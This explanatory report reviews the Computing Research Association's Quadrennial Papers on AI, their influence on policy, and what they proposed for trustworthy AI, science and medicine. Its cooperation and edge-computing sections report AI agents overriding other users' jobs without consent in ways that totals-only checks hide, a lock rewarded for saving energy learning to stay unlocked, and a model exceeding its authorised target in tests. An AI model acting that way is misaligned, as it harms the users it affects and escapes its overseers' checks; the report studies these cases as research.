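# The Computing Community Consortium's Quadrennial Papers on AI, 2020 and 2024–25

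## What are the Quadrennial Papers, and how do they address policymakers?

The Quadrennial Papers are short white papers on computing research. The Computing Research Association (CRA) publishes a new set every four years, around the US presidential election, to tell policymakers which research it thinks the country needs. The authors are mostly university computer scientists, with some from companies such as IBM, Microsoft and VMware. AI was one of five themes in the 2020 round and is the main subject of two papers in the 2024–25 round.

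CRA dates from 1972 and represents nearly 300 North American academic units, laboratories, centers and companies (Cowit, Tadimalla and colleagues, *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education*, 2025). Most of the papers come from one of its committees, the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), which brings researchers together to propose new directions for the field. CRA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much academic computing research, founded the CCC in 2006 (Griffin and Hazenbush, *CCC Receives $5 Million NSF Award to Continue Catalyzing the Research Community*).

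The series began in 2008. Early topics included robotics, synthetic biology and the Internet of Things, according to the Computing Research Association's announcement of the 2020 round, *CRA Releases ‘2020 Quadrennial Papers’ Focused on Illuminating Computing Research Challenges* (2020). The 2020 round opened in late October with four papers on core computer science. The five AI papers, summarized by Hunter (2020) in *CCC Quadrennial Papers*, followed on November 19, and two late additions came out in March 2021.

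The next round opened on January 16, 2025 with six papers, five of them led by members of the CCC's council (Gill, 2025, *CRA Releases 2024-2025 Quadrennial Paper Series, Including Many CCC Led Papers*). Three more followed in February, on AI and jobs, AI in healthcare, and doctoral study (Hazenbush, *CRA Releases Three New Quadrennial Papers*). The round seems to have ended with these nine papers. In November 2025, Hazenbush's February announcement was still the only item under the series' tag in CRA's bulletin. By August 2026, the CCC had posted nothing newer than January 2025 under its own tag, though that tag is incomplete, since it omits the February papers. *The Imperative for Grand Challenges in Computing*, a later CCC paper by Regli, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), appears to be outside the series.

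The table lists the papers from both rounds that deal mainly or partly with AI and robotics. It summarizes their requests, based on the announcements and the Computing Research Association's running list, *CCC Quadrennial Papers*.

| Paper | Lead committee | Release | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Intelligence at the Edge* | CCC | Nov 19, 2020 | Research on running AI close to its users instead of in a central cloud |
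| *Artificial Intelligence and Cooperation* | CCC | Nov 19, 2020 | Research on how people and AI systems can cooperate |
| *Interdisciplinary Approaches to Understanding Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Society* | CCC | Nov 19, 2020 | Joint work by computing and other disciplines on AI's social harms |
| *The Rise of AI-Driven Simulators* | CCC | Nov 19, 2020 | A research agenda for simulators that use AI |
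| *Next Wave Artificial Intelligence* | CCC | Nov 19, 2020 | Research to make AI robust, explainable and accountable |
| *Infrastructure for Artificial Intelligence, Quantum and High Performance Computing* | CCC | Autumn 2020 | Shared resources for the three fields |
| *Robotics Enabling the Workforce* | CCC | Autumn 2020 | Investment in robotics research, education and training |
| *Imagine All the People* | CCC | Mar 31, 2021 | Research that combines citizen science with AI |
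| *Imperative for Educating the Next Generation Robotics Technology Workforce* | CCC | Jan 16, 2025 | Robotics education from school to professional training |
| *Enabling the AI Revolution in Healthcare* | CCC | Feb 2025 | Federal support for secure repositories of health data |
| *Empowering the Future Workforce* | CRA's industry and education committees | Feb 2025 | Funding for AI education and for reskilling workers |

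### Writing for people in government

CRA openly ties the releases to changes of government. Its January 2025 announcement, Hazenbush's *CRA Launches 2024-2025 Quadrennial Paper Series as New Administration Takes Office*, promises "actionable recommendations aligned with national priorities." The first papers of 2020 appeared days before the November 3 election, and the AI papers about two weeks after it. In 2025 the first batch came out four days before the inauguration. That is late for a transition team to absorb anything new, so the new administration's first budget request was probably a more realistic target.

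The papers are brief and assume little technical knowledge. Clifford Lynch, who recommended the 2020 set to a mailing list on networked information, found them "clear, brief and fairly non-technical", though he said he had not yet read them all (Lynch (2020), in *Computing Research Association (CRA) Quadrennial White Papers*). The papers report no new experiments. They summarize existing work, describe a national problem it could help with, and end with a list of recommendations for the government.

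*A National Research Agenda for Intelligent Infrastructure* (Lopresti and Shekhar, 2021) is typical. It opens with the benefits of "strategic, sustained Federal investments" before defining the technology, which is roads, bridges and power grids with sensors and computing built in. It then reviews ten CCC papers from 2017 and connects the same research to the concerns of 2020: the pandemic and other disasters, jobs, sustainability and social justice. A table pairs trends with recommendations. For example, it recommends sensors and computing along highways in response to more automated and shared vehicles. The research agenda had changed less than the reasons for funding it, and Lopresti and Shekhar write that "[m]uch of what was written in the CCC's 2017 whitepapers remains relevant today."

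National leadership is the most durable of these reasons. Hunter introduced the 2020 AI papers by calling investment critical to keeping the US's leading role in AI, and the 2025 robotics paper makes a similar appeal to the country's competitive edge. The argument suits readers with no particular interest in computing, but it is little help in choosing which research to support because almost any field can use it.

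Many of the requests are for research money, and the authors belong to the community that would receive it. NSF also funds the CCC. Griffin and Hazenbush reported a two-year, $5 million award, and in August 2026 NSF renewed its support through 2030, according to Mackoul (2026), in *NSF Funds Four More Years of CCC Visioning*. A new CCC chair takes office only after NSF approves, according to the National Center for Supercomputing Applications' *Bill Gropp Named Chair of CRA's Computing Community Consortium*.

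The papers disclose some of this. In the 2024–25 round, a standard notice attributes the opinions to "the authors and CRA" and not to the authors' affiliated organizations. The Computing Research Association's *Prioritizing Computing Research to Empower and Protect Vulnerable Populations* (2025) adds that NSF supported the paper through the CCC. In its longer reports and blog posts, the CCC also states that the views are not necessarily NSF's. None of this makes the requests wrong, but policymakers should read them as one side's argument in a competition for public money.

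### The case put to Congress in 2025

*Reclaiming the Future* (Aiken, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct appeal to Congress and the next president, and is the only paper in the January 2025 batch that the CCC did not lead. In five pages, it warns that the US could lose its lead in information technology research. Three of its eight authors worked at CRA, including Brian Mosley, who had co-chaired an earlier report with much the same message. A coalition of science advocates released that report on Capitol Hill in 2019, and CRA staff and a CCC council member took part (Mosley, 2019, *Second Place America?*). Aiken and colleagues concede that most of their observations are not new, but they say the situation has changed because of China, which they call the first rival in nearly a century to seriously challenge American scientific leadership.

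Their first concern is federal research funding. Federally supported basic research was 0.20 percent of GDP in 2019, the latest year for which they had data and the lowest level since 1980. NSF received a historic increase in fiscal year 2023 and lost most of it in 2024. They also cite one estimate that the budget caps of 2011 to 2021 reduced growth in research spending by $200 billion, and another that non-defense government research has a return of 150 to 300 percent.

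These numbers support the case unevenly. The GDP figure was already more than five years old, and it does not show that researchers had less money in 2019 than in 1980. Spending can rise while its share of GDP falls, if the economy grows faster. The return on investment is an average for all non-defense research, so the return on an additional dollar for computing could be higher or lower.

The second concern is talent. Aiken and colleagues want the US to keep attracting foreign students and to send more of its own into research careers. They admit that hard data on visas is difficult to obtain, and rely on reports of students who were admitted to a university but could not get a visa. The third concern is openness. They accept that foreign organizations exploit the openness of American research, but argue that restrictions on scientific collaboration slow research. They ask for security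 rules that are transparent, uniform and stable, and that do not punish researchers for conduct that was legal at the time.

The authors also explain why American companies still dominate the market, and why large language models came from the West, if American research is in decline. They argue that research budgets, papers and patents are leading indicators, which move first, while commercial success is a lagging indicator of investments made long before. They credit the country's position in AI to research from the 1980s and 1990s and expect today's investments to have their greatest effect in 20 to 30 years. China looks strong on the leading indicators. They write that it passed the US in highly cited computer science publications a decade earlier and files twice as many patent applications a year.

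This answer is reasonable but hard to test. The lag is so long that no result the president or Congress of 2025 could see would count against it. Basic research in AI did come well before the products, but AI is a success chosen in hindsight. Aiken and colleagues do not compare it with fields where decades of public funding led to no industry, so readers cannot tell how reliably public funding predicts one. Counts of papers and patents are also weak measures of quality.

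They end with four recommendations:

1. Congress should fully fund the research budgets that it authorized in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. (An authorization sets a target; only a later appropriation supplies the money.) At a minimum it should restore the 2023 levels and exempt the agencies from future cuts.
2. Federal research agencies should explore the needs and costs of cooperative research programs for undergraduates, with new money, so that more domestic students go on to advanced degrees.
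3. The government should redesign student visas to attract talent while protecting research, for instance with a fast track to permanent residence for people who earn a science or engineering PhD in the US.
4. Congress and the president should reaffirm National Security Decision Directive 189, the policy that fundamental research stays unrestricted as far as possible and that the government uses classification where it needs control.

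The first request has so far been refused. The administration asked for about $3.9 billion for NSF in fiscal year 2026, a cut of more than half. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* reports that a Senate bill then offered $9.0 billion, almost the 2025 level, and a House bill offered $7.0 billion. In January 2026 Congress settled on $8.75 billion, which the American Institute of Physics calculates as a cut of 3.4 percent, with the research account flat. The Department of Energy's Office of Science received a 2 percent increase, to $8.4 billion, according to the University of Washington's *Final FY26 Appropriations Bills Released* (2026).

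ASME's *Congress Finalizes Most FY 2026 Appropriations* welcomes "a significant win," and the result was one compared with the president's request, but it fell short of even the minimum in the CRA paper. NSF's budget fell in 2024, stayed level in 2025, and fell again in 2026. The agencies also didn't get the protection the paper called for. The administration declined to spend $234 million that Congress had set aside for NSF's research equipment and facilities in 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics' *FY2026 National Science Foundation*. The closest thing to a safeguard was a clause in the 2026 bill that bars NSF from cutting any of its directorates by more than 5 percent from the 2024 level.

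The budget also affects the second request. Congress gave NSF's science and engineering education programs $938 million, 20 percent less than in 2024, which makes it harder to start a new undergraduate program. By then, the doctoral paper of February 2025 had turned the general idea into a proposal for a national fellowship. The visa and openness requests depend on decisions other than appropriations. The fourth request would have required little of Congress in any case, because it was for a "sense of Congress" resolution, which states an opinion and is not binding.

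### Did earlier papers change policy?

When CRA launched the 2020 round, it claimed that earlier papers "frequently had notable impact." For example, it said they had helped motivate a "re-envisioning" of DARPA (the Pentagon's advanced research agency), established the need for a Big Data Initiative, strengthened support for a National Robotics Initiative, and laid the groundwork for an AI research roadmap. In the announcement, CRA did not identify the papers or the officials who used them.

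DARPA did change course soon after the first papers. *New Directions at DARPA* (Lazowska and Patterson, 2009) reports that Regina Dugan, who became director in July 2009, told universities the agency would again value fundamental research and stop running projects on strict go/no-go schedules. Lazowska and Patterson had both chaired CRA, and Lazowska was the CCC's first chair, so they had good reason to credit the association's papers. Their article doesn't mention the papers, but it covers what Dugan said rather than what persuaded her.

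Dugan gave her own reasons to a House committee, in testimony that the Computing Community Consortium quoted on its blog. DARPA's funding for university researchers had fallen by about half in real terms between 2001 and 2008, and yearly go/no-go decisions made it hard for universities to commit to graduate students. Computer scientists had been making the same complaints, and according to the blog post, the previous director attacked them for it. The community's pressure therefore plausibly had some influence, though whether a white paper did is a separate question.

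Council members who take jobs at a government agency are a firmer link to policymakers than papers are, because they can carry the computing community's ideas there themselves. The Computing Community Consortium's *CCC for Visioning Groups* lists Peter Lee, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as a member of the first CCC council. Lee then went to DARPA to run a new office that restored basic research programs in several areas of computing, as Lazowska (2010) reported in *Peter Lee on the future of DARPA*.

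The CCC's own documents support only a modest version of the claim about robotics. The CCC backed a research roadmap that appeared in September 2009, two years before the National Robotics Initiative began. But *Next Generation Robotics* (Christensen, Okamura and colleagues, 2016), a study that the CCC sponsored, describes the roadmaps as "not directly aligned" with the initiative, and useful mainly for charting the field and measuring its progress. "Buttressing support" may still be fair, but it would be a stretch to say that the CCC's work produced the program, which by 2016 had spent more than $150 million on over 200 projects. CRA's announcement gives no evidence for its claim about the Big Data Initiative.

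The AI roadmap is a different sort of example because the CCC produced it with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) proposed national research centers, shared data and computing, and training programs, all with sustained federal funding. Earlier CCC papers probably fed into this later CCC report, but that is not evidence that they influenced government. Griffin and Hazenbush concluded from the roadmap that success takes a strong network, good working relations with policymakers and years of persistence, which would make a white paper one step in a long campaign.

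There is little independent evidence of the papers' effect on policy. A review panel that met the CCC's leaders at NSF in December 2019 was "impressed" by their account of its progress, according to the National Science Foundation's *Computing Community Consortium Reverse Site Visit Report* (2021). But the panel was judging the CCC as a whole, at the invitation of the CCC's funder, and largely on material the CCC had supplied. Lynch, an outside reader, found the 2020 papers useful, but he was recommending them to librarians and technologists, not making policy. Neither source links a federal decision to a Quadrennial Paper. The CCC also had no settled way of measuring its effect, and a "new evaluation strategy" was among the improvements it planned to make with the $5 million award.

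### Separate briefs for separate readers

By 2026 the Computing Community Consortium was dividing its advice by audience. In August it published *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI-written software that grew out of a February workshop. The consortium then issued a post for academic researchers in September, one on the federal government's role on October 6, and a brief for industry on October 27. A brief on civilian drones, which Mackoul (2026) introduced in *Next Steps for U.S. Drone Computing*, has separate advice for research funders, policymakers, companies and universities.

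The advice is more specific as a result. In *Reclaiming the Future*, Aiken and colleagues ask "each federal research agency" to look into undergraduate programs. In *U.S. Leadership in the Future of Drone Computing*, Mackoul (2026) sets out recommendations that assign foundational research to NSF and name five other bodies, including the Federal Aviation Administration, that should tie applications to real needs. The recommendations include a shared test facility for 20 universities and more than 100 industry partners, and the report sets milestones for 2028. Officials can see which agency is responsible for each task and later check whether it was done. The appeal to American leadership and the NSF funding both remain.

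The newer briefs also follow the CCC's workshops instead of the electoral calendar. So do its answers to federal requests for information, in which an agency asks the public for advice before it acts. In spring 2026 the CCC reported on two such requests, one from the health department about AI in clinical care and one from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation about the security of AI agents. Mackoul calls these responses "one of the most direct paths" from the research community to federal policy. Her list of what the CCC will produce under its new grant includes reports, briefs and white papers, but not the Quadrennial Papers by name. On the usual cycle, the next round would come around the November 2028 election.

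## What did the papers say would make AI trustworthy?

Three of the five AI papers from November 2020 are mainly about making AI trustworthy, and a fourth, on running AI close to its users, has a passage on safety. Each paper proposes changing something different: how systems learn, how they work with people, who does the research, or what a device is allowed to do.

### New ways of learning

Jenkins, Lopresti and Mitchell (2020), in *Next Wave Artificial Intelligence*, divide the history of AI into waves. From the mid-1950s to the 1980s, programmers hand-coded knowledge as logical rules. From the 1990s, they wrote statistical algorithms that learned from large datasets. The latest wave relies on deep neural networks, which have many layers and are loosely inspired by the brain.

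Most of these networks needed supervised training on thousands to millions of examples that people had labeled. Labeling is expensive, and the labels contain errors and biases. Jenkins and colleagues worried more about brittleness, the tendency to fail unexpectedly when a situation differs enough from the training data. Attackers can exploit a related weakness by subtly altering data to guarantee a particular wrong answer. Systems also absorb and magnify biases, and often even their designers can't tell how they reach a decision. Jenkins and colleagues said these faults together had kept automatic diagnosis and self-driving cars from wide use.

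They proposed five remedies. The first was to combine learning with what people already know. A system that learns only from data has to rediscover the laws of physics, and it may learn something false if the data is sparse for the size of the problem. If known laws are built in (an idea the companion paper on simulators develops), the system needs data only to fill the gaps, which would save data and energy. It might also be easier to explain, because people developed that knowledge to understand something.

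The second remedy was to depend less on labeled data. Jenkins and colleagues suggested self-supervised learning, in which a system learns to predict one part of its data from the rest; reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards; and active learning, in which it chooses which examples to ask about. They took young children as their model. Children explore out of curiosity and learn what causes what, which lets them apply a lesson from one situation to a similar one. Jenkins and colleagues considered this central to common sense, and wrote that machines able to beat the best chess and Go players "lack the common sense of a toddler."

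Their third remedy was to join deep learning to probabilistic models such as Bayesian networks, which represent how the likelihood of one thing depends on others. These models reason well under uncertainty but take a lot of work to build by hand, while neural networks are good at finding patterns. The authors also wanted the hybrids to represent causes. A system that learns only correlations may detect that patients on a certain drug are sicker than others, but it needs a causal model to determine whether the drug harms them or doctors give it to the sickest people.

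The last two remedies concern institutions. Companies are rewarded for being first to market and academics for publishing the newest result, so ethics comes second. Jenkins and colleagues asked for interdisciplinary research on AI ethics, and for rewards in industry and publishing that take ethics into account from the start. They also listed the people who might be held liable for a failure, from the theorist behind the algorithm to the person operating the system, and noted an early tendency to blame the operator. They left the question of liability to lawmakers and insurers, with computing researchers explaining how complex systems fail.

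### Common sense since 2020

Learning without labels was the right bet. Large language models grew out of self-supervised learning, in which they learn to predict the next piece of a text, so ordinary writing supplies the answers. OpenAI had already presented GPT-3, which it trained this way, in May 2020, so the bet was not a long shot. Reinforcement learning has become the other main ingredient. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of that model, OpenAI credits years of research on both reinforcement learning and pre-training, the stage that is largely self-supervised.

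The authors' predictions about common sense were less accurate. They expected progress to come from merging data-driven AI with symbolic logic, and from new ideas about analogy, abstraction and child development. Neural networks have made much progress without that merger. On SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions on space, time, social situations and trick wording, nine people averaged 83.7 percent. The site's maintainers have since crossed out their statement that people outperform every model. GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games.

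Logic did return, but in a program separate from the neural network. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists among recent advances AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A neural network helped find the argument, and a symbolic program formally verified it by checking every step. Jenkins and colleagues had hoped for a single system that did both.

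The diagnosis of brittleness has held up better. Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right every time over repeated runs and close variants of a question. Some of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time and errs at random gets four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time. The questions were also selected to be hard for models, since each original question was included only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong. The scores therefore don't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general, but they show that the best models still fail at some.

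Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and a second test found a much wider gap there. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked 522 questions about what images and videos imply without showing, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars or why someone stopped running after a bus. People scored 93.1 percent, while the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6 percent. Most models did worst on social situations. Reviewers kept only questions on which people agreed, which raises the human score, but hardly by enough to explain a 40-point gap. The gap is closing quickly, since GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 30.0 percent. The comparison with a toddler now fits vision and social understanding far better than text or abstract puzzles.

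Melanie Mitchell, one of the paper's three authors, still agrees with its diagnosis. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, she writes that AI systems perform extremely well but then fail, often unexpectedly, and that they struggle with tasks that "differ sufficiently" from their training data, the same words as in 2020. One of her examples, math word problems that models got wrong when someone added irrelevant details, is probably out of date. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she also argues that AI doesn't think or reason as humans do. That may be true, but a system can be reliable enough for a particular job even if it is quite unlike a person.

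Jenkins and colleagues' proposal to change what earns researchers credit has been partly tried. Major AI conferences began asking researchers to describe the ethical or social impact of their work, though requiring a statement mostly doesn't change what earns credit. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) cites studies which found that researchers often opt out or write very little, and tend to stress benefits over harms.

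### Cooperation and control

Bertino, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cooperation*, began by noting that people are increasingly willing to let machines decide. They wanted systems that work with people instead of simply deciding for them. They used "cooperation" broadly, to cover both AI systems that all share one goal and self-interested agents that help each other because they expect to meet again.

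Their questions fall into five groups. One is about architecture, such as how the separate AI systems in a car or a house could act as a whole. Another is about teamwork with people, such as how much a system should explain when time is short and when it should step in. A third is about mechanism design, a branch of economics that starts from a good outcome and works backward to rules that would lead self-interested participants to it. The other two, on human preferences and on control, bear most directly on trust. The authors asked for a federally funded research program on these questions, with a technical core and contributions from psychology, linguistics, law and philosophy. They did not suggest a budget or an agency to run it.

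Their example for preferences is a person who eats a candy bar today and thinks they should go to the gym tomorrow. The candy bar is a revealed preference, visible in behavior, and the gym is a latent one. The two can conflict because of present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to whatever happens now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a workout costs 6 units of effort on the day and brings 8 units of health later, that an evening at home with a candy bar counts as zero, and that the person gives everything in the future half its value:

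- Today, both the effort and the benefit of tomorrow's workout are in the future. The workout is worth ½ × (8 − 6) = 1, so the person plans to go.
- Tomorrow, the effort is immediate and only the benefit is halved. The workout is worth ½ × 8 − 6 = −2, so the person stays home.

An AI system that uses inverse reinforcement learning watches what people do and infers the goals that best explain it. In this example, it sees only evenings at home, concludes that the person prefers them, and starts ordering candy bars. More observation makes it more confident in that conclusion. A designer could build present bias into the system's model of people, but behavior alone can't show whether someone has that bias or just dislikes gyms. Bertino and colleagues suggested asking people what they think they should do, but people also claim to want things that merely sound good. The paper left open which preference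 a cooperative system should serve.

They described a loop in which people hand some decisions to AI, stop paying attention, and then hand over more, losing control even if no system resists its owners. People who stop paying attention give less feedback, and AI systems need that feedback to keep up with changes in a society's idea of what is fair. Automated decisions might also change what people want. A helpful system needs to be able to predict people, but that ability is just as useful for manipulating them.

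In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) simulated a situation that this kind of delegation produces, in which several users each give a request to their own agent and the agents compete for something scarce. The researchers compared these teams with a single agent that served everyone. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could message each other.

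| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent per user | One agent for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |
| Queue for software changes | Value merged before the deadline, as a share of the best plan | 81% | 92% |

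The teams failed in ways that users might not notice. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents canceled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. The runs with this interference usually had higher total scores, so someone who checked only the totals would have seen an improvement. These simulations show what people could miss if they stopped paying attention, but not whether real people do stop.

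Clear rules helped a great deal. In the clinic, the researchers told agents not to put urgent patients off with alternatives, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Success for Opus 5 rose to 95.3 percent, well above the single agent's rate. In the software queue, a team with a leader, a known order of priority and an instruction to drop the last item reached 97 percent, and Opus 5 agents that only knew the order did about as well. These results support Bertino and colleagues' interest in rules for encounters between agents. But each fix was specific to its setting, and somebody had to know the right priorities to write them down, which is hard for people who have stopped paying attention. Using one agent for everyone avoids much of the trouble, but that agent then decides whose request takes priority.

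### Research across disciplines

*Interdisciplinary Approaches to Understanding Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Society* (Venkatasubramanian, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) argues that the trouble starts with who builds AI. Computer scientists learn to ask what a system can do and how, but seldom whether anyone should build it. The resulting harms, such as biased decisions, feedback loops that entrench inequality, and mass surveillance, come from how technology and society interact, so the paper holds that narrow technical fixes can't cure them. Fairness and privacy need to be clearly defined as concepts before anyone turns them into formulas. Adding ethics to a finished product rarely works, and organizations often reuse a system in settings far from those its designers had in mind.

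Lending illustrates their point. A bank could approve the same share of applicants from two groups, or require the same likelihood of repayment from every applicant. If the groups repay at different rates, it generally can't do both. Researchers can prove mathematically that the two standards conflict, which is a real contribution, but mathematics can't determine which one the bank should use.

The authors made four proposals:

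1. Large research centers, led jointly by people from computing, the humanities and the social sciences, plus smaller grants for mixed teams. Funding should last longer than the usual two or three years.
2. New measures of success, to complement technical ones such as accuracy and speed, and to reward researchers for working across fields.
3. Training that starts before specialists get set in their ways, including summer schools for doctoral students, fellowships, and programs that reach community colleges and schools.
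4. Support for building a community across the disciplines.

Research has since moved the other way. Markus and colleagues analyzed more than 100,000 AI preprints posted between 2014 and 2024. They inferred each author's discipline from earlier publications and trained a classifier to find sentences about ethical or social concerns. Such sentences made up 20.9 percent of the text from teams with social scientists or humanists, compared with 7.8 percent from teams of computer scientists alone. But the computer science teams' share of all such writing rose from 49.0 percent in 2014 to 71.2 percent in 2024, while the share from teams with social scientists or humanists fell from 25.7 to 3.8 percent.

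So the partnerships that Venkatasubramanian and colleagues wanted had not become the norm by 2024. It is harder to tell whether the research suffered as a result. The classifier detects only whether a paper mentions fairness, not how well it treats the subject. The method also counts people as computer scientists if at least 90 percent of their past work was in computing or engineering, even if they now study social questions. Some computer scientists may have adopted the outlook that the 2020 paper called for without working with researchers from other fields.

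Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the paper's first author, later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and helped create the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The Blueprint sets out protections for people affected by automated systems, and calls for evaluating and redressing harms to communities as well as to individuals. Both the paper and the Blueprint address social harm, but there is no evidence that one led to the other. Like Peter Lee's move to DARPA, the appointment put a computing researcher in a position to shape policy directly.

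The Blueprint prompted a CCC workshop in May 2023. About half of the 53 participants were members of communities that AI affects, or advocates for them. *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society* (Venkatasubramanian, Gebru and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants complained that academics receive the grants while the people who know the problem firsthand often work unpaid. NSF, for example, can easily fund students but faces more restrictions on paying community partners. The participants wanted people outside universities to share leadership, which went beyond the 2020 paper's proposal to share it among academic disciplines.

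### Limits on what a device may do

*Artificial Intelligence at the Edge* (Bertino and Banerjee, 2020) describes a more concrete safety problem, because many devices at the edge of a network act on the physical world. Its example is a smart lock that opens a house door when an authorized user arrives. With reinforcement learning, a device learns by trying different actions and keeping the sequence that earns the most reward. If the lock is rewarded for saving energy, it might learn to leave the door unlocked because that uses the least power.

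Bertino and Banerjee describe two ways to prevent this. Designers can include safety in the reward, so that leaving the door open lowers it, but a large enough energy saving could still outweigh the loss. Alternatively, they can add a layer between the learning system and the door that blocks unsafe actions and inserts safe ones, such as locking up after someone enters. This layer works regardless of what the system has learned, but it protects only against dangers its designers thought of.

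Both approaches are still in use. OpenAI tested whether its models would exceed their instructions when a task was difficult or impossible. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Better training can evidently achieve a lot, but the older model's result shows why a developer would also want an outer layer of safeguards. Paliskara and colleagues tested one such layer, which made agents read each other's messages before committing to an action, and found that it helped.

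Someone has to specify what counts as safe. Bertino and Banerjee call this a major challenge because the answer depends on the user, the application and the situation, especially where many devices act together. For example, a lock that should keep strangers out at night should probably still let firefighters in. They suggest exploring transfer learning, in which a system adapts what it learned in one setting to another. But a learned safety policy could itself be brittle and fail in a house unlike the ones where it was learned.

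## What did the papers ask for so that AI could serve science and medicine?

For science and medicine, the papers mostly asked for large datasets that researchers could share, shared computers to process them, and rules that give people access to both. The 2020 round made this case for science in general, and one paper in the 2024–25 round made it for healthcare.

### Simulators that learn

Foster, Parkes and Zheng (2020), in *The Rise of AI-Driven Simulators*, explain an ordinary simulation with a weather forecast:

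1. The computer divides a region such as North America into small cells and gives each one a measured temperature and pressure.
2. It applies a rule that calculates each cell's values a minute later from its current values and those of its neighbors.
3. It repeats the second step until it reaches the day of the forecast.

Forecasting a week's weather in one-minute steps means repeating the calculation 10,080 times. Smaller grid cells make the forecast more accurate, but halving their width quadruples their number. Computers are in some respects no longer getting faster, so forecasters can't count on new hardware to handle finer grids.

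A neural network can learn to imitate one slow step of a calculation, or replace the whole calculation and produce a forecast directly from measurements. AI can also choose which computation to run next, or which drug or material is worth making and testing. And it might simulate systems without known equations, such as people responding to an evacuation order or an economic stimulus.

Weather forecasters have since used AI for the whole calculation. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put an AI model into regular operation alongside its physics-based one, and reported that the AI model was more accurate on many measures. The AI model still depends on physics-based simulation, because it was trained on decades of past weather that the center had reconstructed by fitting such a simulation to measurements.

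Weather suits this approach unusually well, because forecasters have long records from all over the world and find out within days whether they were right. Other fields face more of the obstacles that Foster and colleagues list. Data has to be plentiful, detailed and representative, and someone has to pay for collecting it before there are models to show its value. Foster and colleagues, like Jenkins and colleagues, wanted the model to have physical laws built in and to report its uncertainty. A strategy that works in a simulation may also fail in reality if the simulation leaves out something important.

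### Taxes in a simulated economy

Foster and colleagues mention recent research that used reinforcement learning to study taxes, but they don't cite it. They almost certainly meant *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), which used the same method. It appeared in April 2020, and Parkes and Zheng were among its authors.

The researchers built a small world in which four AI agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. The agents differ in skill, so a house earns the least skilled 11.3 coins and the most skilled 22.2. Each agent learns to earn coins with as little labor as it can. A planner learns to set tax rates for seven income brackets, and the game shares the revenue equally among the agents. The planner's reward is the total number of coins multiplied by an equality score, which runs from 0 (one agent owns everything) to 1 (all own the same amount).

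Compared with no taxes, the planner's policy raised equality by 47 percent and cut production by 11 percent, so the product of the two rose by about 31 percent (1.47 × 0.89 ≈ 1.31). That product was also 16 percent higher than under a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly earnings respond to tax. The agents behaved in some familiar ways. The least skilled gathered materials and sold them to the most skilled, who built the houses, and agents learned to lower their taxes by alternating between high and low incomes.

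Zheng and colleagues then paid people to play a version of the game. One of the learned tax schedules did about as well as the Saez formula on equality times production, and better than having no taxes. It beat every alternative on a second measure, which gives more weight to poorer players. The researchers removed trading because they couldn't design a usable interface for it, and they cut the income thresholds to a third of their original level because people produced less. People also blocked one another from the wood and stone, which the AI agents had not learned to do. The planner's advantage over the formula shrank when players behaved in ways absent from its training, which is the transfer problem Foster and colleagues describe.

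The number of agents is another problem. Foster and colleagues wanted simulations of thousands or millions of agents. In a follow-up with the same main title, *The AI Economist* (2021), the gain over the Saez formula in one layout was more than 12 percent with four agents and 8.6 percent with ten. In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a later paper on the method, the researchers call their work a proof of concept and don't endorse its policies for real use.

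Even with a perfect simulation, people would still have to choose the goal. Using equality multiplied by production as the goal is one political judgment among many, and a planner rewarded only for production would have abolished taxes. Foster and colleagues ask whose interests such a goal serves, and they request investment in ethics as well as in curated data, efficient software, large-scale hardware and basic research on AI.

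### Computing for researchers

Ian Foster also helped write the paper on hardware. Gropp, Banerjee and Foster (2020), in *Infrastructure for Artificial Intelligence, Quantum and High Performance Computing*, describe three shortages:

- **Capability:** researchers lack access to machines powerful enough for the largest jobs, such as training GPT-3.
- **Capacity:** there is too little computing time in total for everyone who needs it.
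- **Usability:** the machines don't fit well with the software and working methods of different fields.

The third shortage is application software. Gropp and colleagues say it is often a bigger barrier than hardware, and that the federal government has historically supported it poorly. Coordination is also weak, because agencies fund supercomputers, AI institutes and quantum research separately, while a single project may need several kinds of machine at different stages. The paper asks for money for shared projects and combined systems as well as for each field, but doesn't say how much or which agency should lead.

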